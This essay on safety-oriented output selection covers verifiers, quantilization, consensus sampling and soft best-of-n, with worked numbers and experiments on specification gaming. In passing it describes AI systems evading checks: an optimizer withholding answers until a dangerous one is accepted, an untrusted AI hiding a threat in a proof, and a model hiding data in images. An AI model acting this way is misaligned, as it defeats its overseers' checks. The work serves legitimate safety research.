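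Fischer's remedy is to add a random restriction. The user picks a random rule that gives every possible output a number from 1 to m, and accepts only passing outputs with the number 1. Suppose 10¹² outputs pass, 1,000 of them are dangerous, and m is 10⁸. About 10,000 passing outputs meet the restriction, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 1 in 100,000. If m is large enough that only about one acceptable output remains, the optimizer has no choice left, and the result is roughly a uniform draw from all passing outputs, as if the user had filtered random text.

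The hard part is choosing m without knowing how many outputs pass. If the optimizer returns nothing, lowering m is risky, because the optimizer may be withholding acceptable answers until m is low enough for it to return a dangerous one.

A commenter objected that dangerous outputs may not be rare. For example, a plan for curing cancer could leave the default passwords on its databases because the task doesn't require changing them, and outsiders could then steal the AI. Fischer thought ordinary security could handle such leaks, and that this is easier than defending against a superintelligence. He agreed that the method fails if a large share of the passing outputs is dangerous, and thought this was true of every approach that limits optimization.

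### Attempts that act before the check

A filter that discards a failed draft discards only text. The Outcome Pump rewinds the whole world after a failure. An agent that works on a live system can do neither, so the harm from its failed attempts remains. If the attempts are independent and the company continues until one passes, it makes 1/p attempts on average, and the expected total harm is

$$\frac1p\,\mathbb{E}_P[h].$$

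The same expression is an upper limit on the harm from a single accepted output. When attempts take effect before the check, it equals the expected harm of the whole series.

For the script that moves a customer database, one draft in 100 passes and one in a million wipes the backups. If the company tries each draft on its live server, the chance of losing the backups before it finds a working script is about 1 in 10,000, even if the check then rejects every draft that wipes them. Running the same check on an isolated copy of the server would remove that risk.

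One attempt can also affect later ones by damaging the server, changing the tests or leaving files for them to find. The attempts are then no longer independent draws, and p may change between them. In Kwa's game, the agent kills the operator partway through building the tower, so a check on the finished tower comes too late.

An output can also affect the people who read it. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, points out that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an untrusted AI might be valid and still contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. He considers letting an automatic filter read the proof and report only whether the AI succeeded. That one bit is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but it isn't enough for a company that wants a date function, because the company needs the code itself.

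## Combining a check with quantilization

A pass/fail check doesn't help a company find the best of many passing drafts, and on a very hard task it permits an enormous density ratio. Quantilization can reduce both problems, because a quantilizer ranks drafts by a score and its designer caps the density ratio in advance.

### Taylor's theorems

A quantilizer gives each output in the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution 1/q times its base probability and gives all other outputs zero probability. (If tied outputs straddle the cutoff, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.) Suppose each output also does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score ignores. Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, or 100 times when q = 0.01. The proof is the same as for the filter's limit on harm.

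Only a cap on density ratios can give this guarantee for every possible hidden cost. If a selection rule makes one output 150 times as likely, and that output is the only costly one, the expected cost rises 150-fold.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap achieves a higher expected score. The expected score is highest when the highest-scoring output gets as much probability as the cap allows, which is 1/q times its base probability, then the next highest does, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens when the chosen outputs have a combined base probability of q, so the result is the quantilizer. Any other rule under the cap would have to move probability from these outputs to ones that score no better.

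The random choice within the top fraction is essential. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers rules that add to the score a bonus for resembling human behavior, then return the single output with the highest total. If that output has a base probability of one in a billion, the rule makes it a billion times more likely, despite the bonus.

### A check as a special case

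If passing drafts score 1 and failing drafts score 0, the top fraction p consists of exactly the drafts that pass, so a quantilizer with q = p samples from the filtered distribution. However, the designer chooses q, while the task and the generator determine p. As the task gets harder, a filter still returns only passing drafts but its density ratio grows, whereas a quantilizer's density ratio stays fixed and its results get worse.

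If q is larger than p, the top fraction q includes some failing drafts, and the quantilizer returns a passing draft p/q of the time. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, it returns a passing draft one time in ten, and each passing draft is ten times as likely to be returned as it was before quantilizing. Lowering q below p has no further effect, because all passing drafts have the same score.

### Rating the drafts that pass

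The company could run its tests first and then quantilize the passing drafts by their ratings. For the date function, p is 0.1, so picking at random from the top tenth of the passing drafts means picking from 1% of the base distribution. The largest density ratio is 100 and the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, with half from the tests and half from the rating. The company might draw 1,000 drafts, keep the 100 or so that pass, and pick at random from the ten with the highest ratings. A larger sample would estimate the rating cutoff for the top tenth more precisely without raising the ratio.

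The tests alone raise the chance of choosing a leaky date function from 0.1% to 1%, and adding quantilization raises it to 10%. Picking the highest-rated of 1,000 drafts would raise it to 63%.

Beirami and colleagues suggest combining a threshold with best-of-n but don't specify a design. One option is to draw drafts until ten have passed and keep the highest-rated one. The table compares this with quantilizing, assuming the company already knows where the top tenth begins. The last column shows how often the chosen draft is rated higher than a random passing draft, counting ties as half.

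| Rule for choosing among passing drafts | Average drafts drawn | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first | 10 | 2.3 | 10 | 50% |
| Take the best of ten | 100 | 3.7 | 100 | 91% |
| Pick from the top tenth | 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 95% |

For the same largest ratio, quantilizing wins more often than taking the best of ten, as Taylor's theorem implies, but it moves the outputs further in KL divergence. A company worried about a rare catastrophe would care more about the ratio, while one worried about losing the generator's general abilities might prefer the best of ten.

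The tests use up part of the cap, and the company can select by rating only within what remains. With a total cap of 100, the company can pick from the top 2% of passing drafts if half of all drafts pass, and from the top 10% if a tenth pass. If only 1% pass, the tests use up the whole cap and the company has to ignore the ratings.

### Testing the top-rated drafts

The company could instead test only the top-rated tenth of all drafts. If 30% of those pass, the accepted drafts make up 3% of the base distribution, and the largest ratio is 33, or 3.5 nats on a log scale. Since 10% of all drafts pass, the accepted drafts are the top-rated 30% of passing drafts, which is a milder selection than before. The chance of a leaky draft is about 3%.

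Rating drafts before testing them saves money when testing costs more than rating. The company rates about 33 drafts for each success but tests only three or four of them. If it tested first and rated only the drafts that passed, it would have to test every draft.

But the company doesn't control the 30%, which depends on how well the rating predicts passing. If the rating and passing were unrelated, 10% of the top-rated drafts would pass and the largest ratio would be 100, or 1,000 if only 1% passed. A pass rate below 10% would also show that the rating favors failing drafts, which is a reason to distrust it.

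Limiting the number of tests removes this uncertainty. If the company tests at most three drafts from the top tenth, no draft's probability can rise more than 30-fold, whatever the pass rate. With a 30% pass rate, the company finds a passing draft 66% of the time, and the largest actual increase is 22-fold.

### Setting the cap first

On a hard task, the company may have to accept a chance of failure to keep the ratio low. Suppose only one draft in 1,000 passes and the company wants no draft to become more than 100 times likelier. For any selection rule Q that respects this cap,

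$$\sum_{y\text{ passes}}Q(y)\;\le\;100\sum_{y\text{ passes}}P(y)=100\times0.001=0.1.$$

No such rule can pass more than 10% of the time. This limit also applies to rules based on retraining, clever prompts or a better search, as long as the company measures the ratio against the original generator.

The company can nearly reach the 10% by drawing up to 100 drafts and returning the first that passes, or nothing if none does. This succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, and makes each passing draft about 95 times as likely to be returned as it would be with a single draw. The table shows the same procedure on easier and harder tasks.

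| Pass probability, p | Highest pass rate under a cap of 100 | Pass rate with at most 100 draws | Actual largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.997% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 63% | 63 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9.5% | 95 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.995% | 99.5 |

The limit on draws barely lowers the pass rate on easy tasks. The loss is largest when p is close to 1/100, but even there the pass rate is at least 63% of the highest possible. A company that knew p could do slightly better. With p = 0.001, it could search until a draft passed in one case out of ten and give up immediately in the other nine, which would also take 100 drafts on average. With the fixed limit, the company doesn't need to know p.

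The cap holds even if the check is wrong or someone has tampered with it, because a draft can't be chosen unless it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it in 100 tries is at most 100 times its base probability. Best-of-100 has the same cap, but with a check, sampling can stop at the first draft that passes, which keeps the ratio well below the cap on easy tasks.

The company has to accept abstentions in return for this guarantee. If passing drafts can receive at most 10% of the probability, at least 90% must go to failing drafts or to no draft at all. The company could get passing drafts more often by raising the cap, which weakens the guarantee, or by using a generator that passes more often, but then it would have to learn to trust that generator's ordinary outputs.

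Abstaining must also be harmless. Returning no date function is safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The limit must cover repeated requests too. If an employee resubmits the task after each of nine failures, the company may draw 1,000 drafts in total, which raises the cap to 1,000.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the same procedure with a different test. The user has several models and believes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which. The sampler draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes each model's probability of producing it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all. It therefore seldom accepts an output that only one model is likely to produce. After R rejections,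 the sampler abstains.

If each draw is accepted with probability Z, the sampler abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, which is the formula above with Z in place of p. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can reduce the worst-case risk without abstaining more often. They also show that unsafe models can influence the result only through a single number from 1 to R + 1, which identifies one of R draws from the safe models or an abstention. With R = 100, this number carries at most 6.7 bits of information.

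Agreement between models could catch harms that the company's tests miss, such as a hidden message in a picture. In a small trial with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture it produced. With R = 4, the sampler never returned one of these pictures and never abstained. The main obstacle is that even safe language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, in which case the sampler nearly always abstains.

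### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks among n outputs with weights proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is called the temperature. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than n times or more than e^(1/λ) times more likely than it was before selection.

As n grows, the results approach the distribution that maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the remaining gap, measured as the divergence of the ideal distribution from the actual one, is at most

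$$\frac1n\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

About 27 draws are enough to guarantee a gap of 0.01 nats at λ = 1, compared with about 550,000 at λ = 0.1. The paper also shows that, in general, this method can't do better than a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Soft selection makes little sense for a check that the company trusts. Suppose e^(1/λ) = 100 and one draft in 1,000 passes. When a batch of 100 contains one passing draft, soft best-of-n picks it only about half the time, because it has a weight of 100 and the 99 failing drafts have a weight of 1 each. Across all batches, soft best-of-n returns a passing draft 4.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for drawing up to 100 drafts and taking the first that passes. The company would do better to discard the failures first and use soft selection on the ratings of the rest. The largest ratio would then be at most e^(1/λ)/p.

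A quantilizer gives every draft above the cut the same density ratio, so an extremely high rating counts no more than one just above the cut. Soft selection, by contrast, keeps favoring higher ratings, up to its caps.

### Which hidden costs justify quantilizing

Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the score misses, but a score can also miss benefits. Carey splits an output's true value into its score and a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. Carey assumes that the hidden part lowers the true value of ordinary outputs by at most k on average, then asks which rule guarantees the highest true value in the worst case.

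| Possible hidden effects | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilize |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Maximize the score or imitate the base |
| Unlimited harm and benefit | Imitate the base |

When there are no hidden benefits, the quantilizer's guaranteed value is its average score minus k/q. Suppose ratings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, true value is measured in the same units, and k is 0.1.

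| Fraction kept, q | Average rating | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |

The best guarantee comes from keeping about the top fifth. Keeping fewer drafts raises the average rating slowly but multiplies the possible loss.

Running a check first leaves much less room for selecting by rating. If a tenth of drafts pass, the tests alone could raise the hidden loss from 0.1 to 1. If the passing drafts have the same spread of ratings as before, keeping the top 80% of them gives the best guarantee, but it is only 0.1 higher than if the ratings were ignored. This guaranteed value is −0.9 plus the value of passing itself. If a working function is worth only half a point more than no function, the company gets a better guarantee by abstaining.

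Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because, as with a filter, selection may keep the harms and lose the benefits that offset them. If an output's hidden benefit can be as large as c, the guaranteed value falls by a further c(1/q − 1), or 9c when q is 0.1. If hidden benefits have no limit, only imitating the base has a guarantee.

This objection is strongest for an agent acting freely in the world, whose ordinary actions may have huge good or bad effects. It matters less for a date function, which can do serious hidden harm but is unlikely to do enormous hidden good. Quantilizing suits tasks like this, where a modest improvement on ordinary outputs is enough and the designers have built what they care about into either the score or the base distribution.

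### Choosing q badly

Even when hidden costs are of the right kind, q can be too large or too small. Suppose the top 0.1% of date functions are leaky and the rest of the top 5% are excellent. With q = 0.5, nine out of ten choices are average or a little better. With q = 0.05, the company gets an excellent function 98% of the time and a leaky one 2% of the time. With q = 0.001, every choice is leaky. If instead every highly rated function were leaky, no value of q would produce a function that is both highly rated and safe, and the company would need a different rating.

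One variant picks among the outputs whose scores are within, say, 10% of the highest score, however many there are. This avoids mediocre results, but it always picks a harmful output if only harmful outputs score that high. It also has no fixed density ratio.

In another variant, the company could ignore the highest-rated 1% of drafts and pick from the next 10%. This would exclude the leaky drafts and still make no draft more than ten times likelier. It is an improvement if the rating is least reliable at the very top, but it depends on knowing where the harmful drafts are. If they were in the next 10%, skipping the top would lower the average rating without excluding them.

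A cap on the score makes q easier to choose, provided ordinary plans can reach the cap. Suppose an AI is asked to make one paperclip, gets no credit for more, and has steel and simple tools. Then at least one safe plan gets nearly the highest possible score, and there are probably many similar plans. A check works the same way, because an ordinary passing draft already gets the top score.

### Many decisions in a row

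MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base distribution picks each number independently and uniformly. An agent that quantilizes each number separately with q = 1/8 always names two numbers above 0.875. If harm occurs only when both numbers are that high, this agent is 64 times as likely to cause harm as the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair as a single decision with q = 1/8 makes harm only 8 times as likely, but lowers the average sum from 1.875 to 1.67.

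Over many decisions, the difference can be extreme. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution picks each option half the time. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but together the choices could form a dangerous program that the base distribution would essentially never produce. A limit on each decision doesn't rule this out, although separate quantilizers would not deliberately coordinate to write such a program.

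A company that wants a firm limit on a whole project therefore has to apply the cap to the project's complete output. If 20 functions shared a cap of 100 equally, each would be limited to a density ratio of about 1.26. A cap of 100 on each function is enough only if no harm depends on a combination of functions.

### Experiments

Carey tested quantilization without a verifier on three simulated games. Each had a true goal and a misleading score that the agents received instead:

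- In Mountain Car, the goal was to drive out of a valley quickly, and the score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, the goal was to keep a one-legged robot moving forward, and the score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, and the goal added a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect endless points.

The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human games. There were 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey compared the quantilizers with agents that imitated all the recordings and agents that used reinforcement learning to maximize the score.

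The maximizing agents exploited the misleading score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than them on the true goal. In Hopper, imitating the top 1% of recordings was substantially better than plain imitation of all of them, but larger fractions brought little improvement. In the other two games, quantilizing was somewhat worse than plain imitation. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would work best.

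The games were also an imperfect test of the theory. The agents learned from a limited number of recordings (the top 1% for Hopper was only about 38 games) and copied them imperfectly, so the cap of 1/q didn't strictly apply. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But the sampling version is simple to implement with a language model, by drawing many outputs, rating them and picking at random from the top fraction. Training a model to behave this way is harder, and a proponent of risk-averse AI called it an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group.

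No published experiment appears to combine quantilization with a verifier. The closest is *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, a robotics study by Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026). A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements for a robot arm, and a simulator predicted whether each was safe and how much progress it would make. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator's predictions.

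One of their rules filtered out the movements that the simulator didn't predict to be safe, then chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. If none looked safe, it chose nothing. When the simulator misjudged the positions of objects, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five proposed movements to 161 with 75 proposed movements, across the same set of situations. All of these choices had passed the safety check. A larger batch was more likely to contain a movement that wrongly looked both safe and productive. Picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the movements that passed would limit this effect, though nobody has measured how much it would reduce progress.

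Khattar and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with a score that combined safety and progress, using 75 proposals at each step. The table shows the best result they highlight for each type of simulator error. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3% of attempts.

| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-n | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-n | Violations, soft |
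|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The best temperature differed among the three types of error, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit. A company using this method would therefore have to tune the temperature to its check's errors, which it may not know about.
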